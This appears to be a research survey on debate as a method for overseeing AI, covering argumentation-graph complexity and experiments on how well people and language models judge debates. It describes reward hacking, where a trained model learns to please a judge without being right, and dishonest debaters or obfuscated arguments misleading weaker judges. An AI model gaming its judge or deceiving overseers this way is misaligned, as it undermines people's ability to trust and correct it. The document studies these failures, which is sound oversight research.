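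Ordyniak and Szeider's example has five arguments and eleven attacks, and deleting arguments 2 and 4 removes all the cycles. Only one of the nine labellings of 2 and 4 leads to a non-empty complete extension. It rejects both, which makes 1, 3 and 5 acceptable, and these three attack 2 and 4 in return. The only preferred extension is therefore $\{1, 3, 5\}$.

Finding the smallest set of arguments to delete is itself NP-complete, but it can be done in manageable time when the set is small. Removing only the even cycles is enough for the $3^k$ bound to hold, but nobody knew a comparably good way to find the arguments to delete in that case. Trying every set of five among 40 arguments means testing 658,008 sets.

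In the graphs from the standard translation, the only cycles are the pairs of opposite answers. Deleting one argument from each pair removes every cycle, so $k$ equals the number of variables. A debate is hard in this way only if it contains many contradictions that neither side can settle and that affect a common conclusion. Twenty unsettled pairs give about 3.5 billion labellings, and 100 give about $5 \times 10^{47}$.

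This count overstates the difficulty when the contradictions are unrelated. Twenty separate pairs need 20 deletions, although a judge can deal with each pair alone. Treewidth captures this. We arrange groups of arguments in a tree so that every argument belongs to some group, every attack falls inside some group, and the groups containing any one argument are connected. The width of the arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width possible. Twenty separate pairs have treewidth 1. The deletion count still covers cases that treewidth misses, such as 40 statements that each attack all the earlier ones, which have treewidth 39 but need no deletions.

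*QBF as an Alternative to Courcelle's Theorem* (Lampis, Mengel and Mitsou, 2018) gives methods for deciding acceptance under preferred semantics in a graph with $n$ arguments and treewidth $w$. They take time $2^{O(w)} \cdot n$ for credulous acceptance and $2^{2^{O(w)}} \cdot n$ for skeptical acceptance. Both times grow linearly with the number of arguments in the debate, but the second grows doubly exponentially with the width. If the hidden constants were 1, a width of 5 would give a factor of 32 for credulous acceptance and about 4 billion for skeptical acceptance. Lampis and colleagues also argued that the second bound is essentially the best possible, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was a standard assumption in 2018. The 3-SAT algorithms that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026 refute the hypothesis, so this argument no longer rules out a faster method.

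### The shape of recorded debates

The recorded debates that researchers have measured are small or simple. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, describe graphs that human annotators made from the play *Twelve Angry Men* and from the debate sites DebatePedia and ProCon. The three acts of the play have 39, 33 and 11 arguments, and the 22 online debates have about 13 each. None of the graphs has a cycle, and no argument attacks or supports more than one other, although up to 11 arguments can attack or support the same claim.

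The absence of cycles in these graphs is weak evidence that debates in general lack them. Sanayei and colleagues used only acyclic graphs because their scoring method requires them. The annotation also misses some cycles. In a debate about random breath tests, one argument is that the tests are effective at deterring drunk driving, and another is that they don't necessarily reduce it. The two contradict each other, but the graph has an arrow only from the second to the first.

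The conclusion that these debates are easy still holds despite this objection. Since each argument targets at most one other and there are no cycles, the attacks form one or more trees. If every attack were mutual, the only cycles would be between pairs of arguments that attack each other. The treewidth would still be 1, and the arguments would still divide into two groups with no attacks within either group. A program could still determine quickly which arguments are acceptable.

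Larger discussions show the same pattern, for a similar reason. In *Who has the last word?*, Boschi, Young and colleagues (2019) collected nearly all the discussions on Kialo, a moderated debating site where users mark each reply as for or against the statement it answers. After dropping those with fewer than 20 arguments, they had 1,511 discussions with a mean of 204 arguments and a median of 68. The site requires each reply to answer exactly one statement, so every discussion is a tree. The researchers turned the supports into extra attacks, which keeps the graph acyclic, so the grounded procedure decides every argument. Reddit discussions are also trees of comments (*Multi-layer network analysis of deliberation in an online discussion platform*, 2024), but a comment there need not be an argument.

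A graph that is easy to evaluate can still give a poor verdict. An unanswered statement stands by default, even if people had simply lost interest, and Boschi and colleagues found that unanswered replies greatly influence which other arguments stand. In their model of a discussion with equal numbers of attacks and supports, if every answered statement has two replies, an answered statement stands with probability one quarter.

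Debates written by AI systems can contain many attacks between arguments when models look for every possible one. In *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto et al., 2026), language models wrote 250 debates of 20 arguments each, arguing both sides. Six other models then scored how strongly each argument attacks each of the others, which takes 380 scores per debate. In four debates that one of these models scored, 57% to 65% of the scores were above zero. In one debate, some models gave 95% to 98% of the pairs a score above zero. A graph without cycles can contain at most half of all possible attacks, so these graphs must contain cycles if every score above zero counts as an attack.

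These graphs must have cycles. At 57%, at least 27 of the 190 pairs of arguments attack each other, and at 95% at least 171 do. The attacks can't all run between two opposing sides, since such attacks could make up at most 53% of all possible attacks. Some arguments therefore attack others on their own side, perhaps because the models contradicted themselves, but more likely because the scoring counts slight tensions as attacks. The average attack score in each of the four debates was only between 0.26 and 0.37. A stricter threshold would remove many attacks, and perhaps most of the cycles. When Misra and colleagues kept only scores above 0.6, the graphs differed depending on which model had done the scoring.

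The methods for nearly acyclic graphs don't help at the highest densities. In a graph of 20 arguments where 171 of the 190 pairs attack each other, removing every cycle means deleting at least 14 arguments, which gives nearly 5 million labellings to check. A program can still check every subset of the 20 arguments. The software negotiations that Cheng and colleagues studied had only one or two mutual attacks each, so nine labellings would be enough if those were the only cycles.

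Misra and colleagues avoid the search by giving each argument a strength. The program repeatedly recalculates every strength, lowering it for strong attackers and raising it for strong arguments that attack those attackers, until the strengths stop changing. They prove that this always happens if the attacks and defences have small enough weights. Cycles then add almost no computation, but the method doesn't resolve the contradictions. With their default settings, the two arguments about Nixon would both end at about 0.82, so the judge would still have to choose between them.

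Debates that are both long and dense could be hard, but the long discussions in these collections are on Kialo, where the format rules out cycles, and the dense ones have only 20 arguments. Scoring every pair of arguments in an average Kialo discussion would take 41,412 judgments and would probably reveal contradictions between branches that the site's format leaves out.

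## How well people and language models judge whole graphs and single paths

A program can easily evaluate the debate graphs that researchers have recorded. A person or language model judging without a program is limited by how many arguments and attacks they can keep track of. Researchers have tested this in two kinds of experiment. In one, people or models read a whole set of arguments, and the researchers compare their answers with the answers a formal rule gives. In the other, a judge reads a short debate or sees a small part of the evidence, and the researchers check whether the judge picks the true answer.

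### People reading small graphs

In *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, Cramer and Guillaume (2019) asked 61 students to imagine looking for buried treasure on an island, where islanders told them where to dig and whom not to trust. For example, Greg said that Hans was untrustworthy, and Hans said the same about Irina, so Greg's argument attacked Hans's and Hans's attacked Irina's. The invented setting kept students from relying on what they already knew about the world.

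The students saw the arguments both in words and as a drawn graph, and marked each argument "accept", "reject" or "undecided". The 12 graphs had three to eight arguments each, 60 in total, and each student judged six graphs. They answered alone, discussed the graph in groups of about three, and then answered again. The results below use the final answers.

A semantics can give several extensions, but each student gave one answer per argument. Cramer and Guillaume therefore counted a semantics as predicting "accept" if every extension contains the argument, "reject" if every extension attacks it, and "undecided" otherwise.

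| Semantics | Match with all 61 students | Match with the 27 who did not default to "undecided" |
|---|---|---|
| CF2 | 75.5% | 79.8% |
| Grounded | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| Semi-stable | 62.8% | 65.8% |
| Stage | 62.8% | 67.0% |

Guessing would match about a third of the time. The difference between CF2 and grounded semantics across all students is too small to be meaningful.

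CF2 semantics does not require an extension to defend itself. It divides the graph into groups of arguments that can reach one another by following attacks, and starts with the groups that nothing outside attacks. In each group it picks a set of arguments that don't attack one another and that can't grow without including an attack. It then deletes whatever the picked arguments attack and moves on to the next groups. Suppose C attacks D, D attacks E, E attacks C, all three attack B, and B attacks A. Grounded and preferred semantics accept nothing here. CF2 picks one of C, D and E, which defeats B, so A belongs to every CF2 extension.

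The 75% match with grounded semantics is weaker evidence of careful reading than it seems. Grounded semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student who ticked "undecided" every time would have matched it on 80%. Cramer and Guillaume also counted an answer as coherent if it fitted the same student's answers about the argument's attackers. For example, a student who rejected all of an argument's attackers had to accept the argument. By this measure 86.7% of answers were coherent, but ticking "undecided" throughout is also perfectly coherent on any graph in which every argument has an attacker.

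Cramer and Guillaume noticed this and looked at the students separately. They set aside 12 students who gave many incoherent answers. Of the other 49, 22 never gave a coherent answer that departed from grounded semantics, which suggests that they took the shortcut of marking anything doubtful as undecided, though the graphs had at most eight arguments. The other 27 worked harder, and CF2 predicted their answers best. The shortcut is a cautious way to treat a disputed claim, but a debate judge who has to name a winner can't use it.

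### Whether people see the attacks

In *Reasoning on conflicting information* (Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues, 2022), each of 130 students read one set of three to five arguments about news reports, scientific publications or the precision of a calculation tool. The students drew the attacks as arrows themselves, instead of being given the graph, and then judged each argument. As in the island experiment, they did each task alone, discussed it in a group and answered again.

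| Graph | People | Possible arrows | Correct at first | Correct after discussion | Chance that all are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C attacks B, B attacks A | 45 | 6 | 83.0% | 89.3% | 51% |
| C and D attack each other, both attack B, B attacks A | 60 | 12 | 77.4% | 82.5% | 10% |
| C, D and E attack in a circle, all attack B, B attacks A | 25 | 20 | 77.4% | 88.1% | 8% |

"Correct" means that the person drew an arrow where the researchers intended an attack and drew none where they did not. The last column is calculated from the column before it, assuming that each person's errors are independent, and was not reported by Guillaume and colleagues. Errors probably cluster in people who misunderstood the task, which would make the true share of perfect graphs higher. But the calculation shows how quickly small error rates add up when a judge has to get a whole graph right, even one with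 only five arguments.

Most of the initial errors were missed attacks. People drew 64% of the intended attacks when working alone and 80% after discussion. They correctly left out 80% of the arrows that didn't belong at first and 81% after discussion. Mutual attacks were especially hard. In the graph where C and D attack each other, only 55% of people drew the arrow from C to D, even after discussion.

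The three-argument chain is a single path, and all the semantics agree on the right answer: C defeats B, so A stands. Yet people's first answers about A did not differ significantly from an even split between "accept", "reject" and "undecided". They clearly tended to accept A only after they had talked. So even a single path of three claims is not always easy for a reader who has to work out what follows from it.

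Across the three graphs, CF2 semantics matched 59.6% of first answers and 72.4% of final answers. Preferred semantics matched 68.0% of final answers and grounded semantics 49.2%. CF2's advantage over preferred semantics comes from the one graph with a circle, where 25 people each judged the two arguments on which these semantics differ. After discussion, 28 of their 50 answers agreed with CF2, six with preferred semantics and 16 with neither.

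Guillaume and colleagues also applied the semantics to the arrows that each person had drawn. CF2 matched that person's final answers only 63.6% of the time, and grounded semantics 55.4%. A program that evaluated these graphs would have given different answers from theirs on more than a third of the arguments. People seem to have judged from the text rather than from their drawings. This is a problem if the judge supplies the attacks and a program does the rest, because the result may not match what the judge thinks. These mismatches don't show whether the person or the program was closer to the truth.

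### Agreement is not accuracy

These experiments measure how often people agree with a semantics, not how often they are right. Guillaume and colleagues acknowledge that their second task had no objectively correct answer for the two graphs on which the semantics differ. They told participants there was one, because people who knew otherwise might not have tried as hard.

The best-fitting semantics also differed between the two experiments. Grounded semantics tied for first in the island experiment and came last in the one with arguments about news and science. Cramer and Guillaume suggest that the larger graphs and invented setting made the island task harder, so more people answered "undecided", but they did not test this explanation.

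Cramer and van der Torre (2023), in *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments*, propose another semantics, SCF2, designed to satisfy two principles. The first is that deleting an argument that every extension attacks should change nothing, since no reasonable party would bring it up. The second is that if neither an argument nor any of its attackers is in an odd cycle, every extension that contains none of the attackers must contain the argument. None of the existing semantics they examined satisfies both principles.

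They report that SCF2 explains the island answers better than any existing semantics. Cramer had helped to collect those answers, so a test on new people would be more convincing. Because there is no agreed standard, when a debate judge and a program disagree about a graph with cycles, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one made a mistake.

### Language models reading whole debates

Sanayei and colleagues gave language models the texts of the debates whose graphs they had collected and asked them to rank the arguments by strength. Each text was a numbered list in speaking order, without the graph's arrows. The researchers compared each ranking with one computed from the graph by a scoring rule called QuAD, which starts every argument at 0.5, then raises its score for strong supporters and lowers it for strong attackers. A rank agreement of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0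 means they are unrelated.

The table gives the average for four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B). The last two columns are for prompts that contained three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning.

| Debate | Arguments | Agreement, plain request | Agreement, worked examples | Recovery of the graph (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DebatePedia debates | about 13 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
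| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 3 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 2 | 33 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 1 | 39 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

The F1 score measures how well the models listed the attacks and supports. It combines the share of listed links that are real with the share of real links that the models listed, and a perfect score is 1. Both scores were lower for the longer acts. A second measure of rank agreement counts the pairs that the models put in the same order as the rule. Leaving ties aside, they did so for about 71% of pairs on the small debates and about 62% on the longest act, compared with 50% for random guessing.

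The models relied partly on the order of the arguments. Shuffling the arguments didn't change the graph, so it would make no difference to a program that works from the graph, but it lowered Llama 3 70B's agreement from 0.45 to 0.34 on the small debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play.

These results are weak evidence about today's judges. The four models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Sanayei and colleagues also tried DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model. It did no better than the best of the four on the play and worse than all of them on the small debates, but it often broke the required output format. The largest Llama model they tested did better than the smaller ones.

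The scoring rule is also a questionable standard. Every argument starts at 0.5, so all unanswered arguments end with the same score, and a model gets no credit for correctly ranking a strong one above a weak one. Low agreement may therefore reflect attention to content as well as failure to follow the structure.

### Models trained to compute extensions

In *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested models on arguments without content. They generated random graphs of 6 to 25 numbered arguments, wrote out the attacks in a standard format, and asked the models to compute the extensions. An answer counted only if the whole extension was correct.

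GPT-4o found the grounded extension for 54% of the graphs and Llama 3 8B for 18% when they had instructions for the round-by-round procedure but no training. After training on 60,000 solved graphs that included the steps of the computation, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, both small models, found it for 95% and 97%. Preferred extensions were somewhat harder, and the trained models found them for 86% and 88% of the graphs when the prompt included the grounded extension. These graphs had only 1.4 preferred extensions on average, so they had little of the branching that makes the problem hard in theory.

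The trained models did worse on graphs larger than any they had seen. On graphs of 26 to 35 arguments, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 averaged 80% and 85%. Versions trained on the answers without the steps averaged 58% and 68%. Learning the procedure therefore helped the models generalise but did not make them reliable.

Li, Fang and colleagues also examined the errors models made when computing grounded extensions. Sometimes a model cited an attack that was not in the graph, misreported a label it had already assigned, or stopped a round too early. The counting program that computes a grounded extension doesn't make these bookkeeping errors, so a language-model judge that could run such a program would have no reason to do this part without one. The experiment didn't test the other half of the job, which is working out which arguments attack which, because the attacks were already written down.

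Han and colleagues tested both halves together on their questions about debate outcomes. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 language model, the whole graph with its weights and, separately, only the texts of the same arguments.

| Depth of the graph | Model reads the texts | Model reads the texts and the graph | Program computes the strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 75.1% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
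| Two levels | 73.9% | 75.1% | 78.4% |

When the model saw the graph, it gave about five fewer correct answers at one level and about 25 more at two others, so the format made almost no difference.

In a separate test on fact-checking with contradictory web pages, Han and colleagues told the model which pages a program had accepted under grounded semantics, and its accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.7%. When the model also had the credibility scores behind the program's decisions, telling it which pages were accepted raised its accuracy from 78.5% to 80.3%.

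### A judge who sees six pixels

Irving and colleagues ran the first debate experiment in 2018, using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network they had trained to recognise digits from six randomly chosen non-blank pixels. It was right on 59.4% of the test images.

Two debaters then saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater named the correct digit and the other a false one. They took turns revealing three pixels each, and the judge decided which of the two digits fitted the six pixels better. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the judge alone was right on 48.2% of images, and the honest debater won on 85.2%. The judge chose among ten digits when working alone but between only two in a debate. But the researchers counted an image as a win for the liar if any of the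 nine false digits succeeded, so the honest debater had to beat all nine.

The liar had to name a digit before the first pixel was revealed. Without that rule, the liar won whenever the judge settled on any wrong digit, and the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This supports the argument that a short path is informative because the debater has committed to a claim.

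Most of the lies that worked were false claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. A 4 can pass for a 9, for example, if nobody can show that the top is open. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest one could not point at a blank space. In debates in words, a judge who sees only what the debaters choose to show may also have trouble learning that something is absent.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Its debaters could reveal only true pixel values, whereas debaters who use words can lie. The experiment's debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge network, so they played almost perfectly against that judge. Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. Irving and colleagues found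 it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they played it only informally.

### Evidence the judge can't see

Many later experiments copied the design in which the debaters know something that the judge doesn't. They usually use QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The debaters can read a long passage and quote from it, while the judge sees only the question and the debate. Debate often beats consultancy in this setting, where consultancy means that a single AI system argues, unopposed, for an answer that may be right or wrong.

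*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Part of the benefit therefore comes from the debaters finding the relevant lines rather than from the judge using the exchange to check an argument. This helps a judge when the document is too long to read, but it is little evidence that one path through the replies tells the judge much about the others, since the judge may be learning the answer from a quotation.

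Without hidden evidence, results are mixed. Kenton and colleagues found that debate does not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The same paper cites a 2026 result by Elasky and colleagues that debate helps only when the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can.

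### Debates in front of people and weaker models

Carro and colleagues ran the largest recent test with human judges, and no text was hidden from them. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or focused on exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each arguing for one statement. In each of three rounds, they wrote at the same time, using at most 100 words each.

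The researchers recruited 507 people online across five experiments. About half held a true general belief about the topic and half a false one. Each person chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. In the basic experiment, the share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which fits 38 and then 53 of 92 people. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The rise is statistically significant, but the final figure of 57.6% is modest. With 92 people, the margin of error is about ten points either way, which includes the 50% that guessing would give. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The result is stronger evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs than that people who read a debate usually get the answer right.

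Judges' confidence at the end of a debate was a useful though imperfect guide to whether they were right. Among people who had read a debate on the question they were judging, including those in the group experiment, 61.3% chose correctly. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74.0% did. At 85 or more the figure was 75.0%, but only 27.6% of judgments reached that level. Irving and colleagues distrust a judge's confidence for a different purpose, as a signal for when to stop a debate.

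Taking a vote among several people helped more. Group votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussion among the judges did not help, with 63.0% correct before it and 62.2% after, although it did improve people's arrows in the experiments on small graphs. One possible reason is that someone who has spotted an attack can show it to the others, while someone who happens to know the truth about supersonic aircraft has nothing similar to show them.

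The same debates did much less for language models.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The title's claim that weaker models do not correct themselves needs some care, because most of these models already knew most of the answers. A judge that starts at 92% has little room to improve, and a skilled case for the false statement can mislead it. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, ended close to chance, which suggests that the false case confused it.

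To imitate mistaken judges, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after, while with a true belief it went from 91% to 93%. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief improved from 4% to 20%. These figures could reflect obedience as much as resistance to evidence, because a model told what to believe may stick to its instructions whatever it reads.

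In three-judge panels made of copies of one model, judges who were right but outvoted gave up the correct answer in 26% of cases, while judges who were wrong and outvoted switched to it in 18%. Requiring these panels to reach consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of different models, outvoted judges were more likely to switch when they were wrong than when they were right. Copies of one model provide little of the protection against individual errors that Irving and colleagues suggested getting from a majority of judges.

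These debates were short, but they were not single paths in the strict sense, because a debater could open a new point in each turn without having to settle the previous one. With simultaneous turns, neither debater could answer what the other was writing in that round. The experiment tests how well judges do with a transcript of up to 600 words whose content both sides selected, without the rule that a debater who switches arguments loses.

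### How long the path should be

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies the use of debates to train a model. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts serve as rewards for another. The model being trained can learn to please the judge without being right, which is called reward hacking. The researchers compared three formats, in which the judge saw only an answer, an answer and a criticism of it, or an answer, a criticism and a reply to the criticism.

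They then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. With this judge, each extra turn made the verdicts track the truth more steadily during training and made the trained model more accurate. In preliminary experiments with the normal judge, a third turn showed no advantage over two. The weakened judge with three turns nearly matched the normal judge's accuracy with two.

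So a longer path can partly make up for a weaker judge, at least between one turn and three. This also helps explain why debate did so little for the stronger models in the table above, since a judge that can already settle the question from the answer and one criticism gains nothing from more debate.

### What follows without a direct comparison

None of these experiments gives judges the same questions both as a whole graph and as a single path. Han and colleagues come closest, but all their formats present the whole set of arguments.

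The scores from the two kinds of experiment can't be compared directly, because they measure different abilities, and a judge could be excellent at one and poor at the other. The students on the island had to work out what follows from given attacks, and they matched a semantics 75% of the time, with three possible answers and every attack drawn for them. Carro and colleagues' judges had to decide which of two answers was true, and they were right 57.6% of the time.

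If someone has already written down the attacks, a judge should let a program compute the result. On random graphs of at most 25 arguments, GPT-4o got the simplest semantics wrong almost half the time, and stronger or specially trained models can only approach the perfect accuracy of a short program. This is a reason to use a program instead of reading the whole graph unaided, but not instead of reading a single path, because a judge who reads a path doesn't need the whole extension.

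The experiment with arrows suggests that debate could help judges notice attacks. People working alone missed more than a third of the attacks, but drew an arrow in only about a fifth of the places where none belonged. In a debate, an opponent can point out an attack, so the judge only has to confirm or reject it. Group discussion may have improved results for the same reason, since members could point to arrows that others had overlooked. But the groups were cooperative, so the experiment didn't measure how often people would accept a false attack from a skilled debater.

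The debate experiments also leave out the case that worries theorists most, an obfuscated argument in which neither debater can find the flaw. Even a judge who never misjudged a single step would fail on such an argument. The questions in the experiments depended on a fact or a few pixels, so the debaters could usually tell where the other side was wrong.
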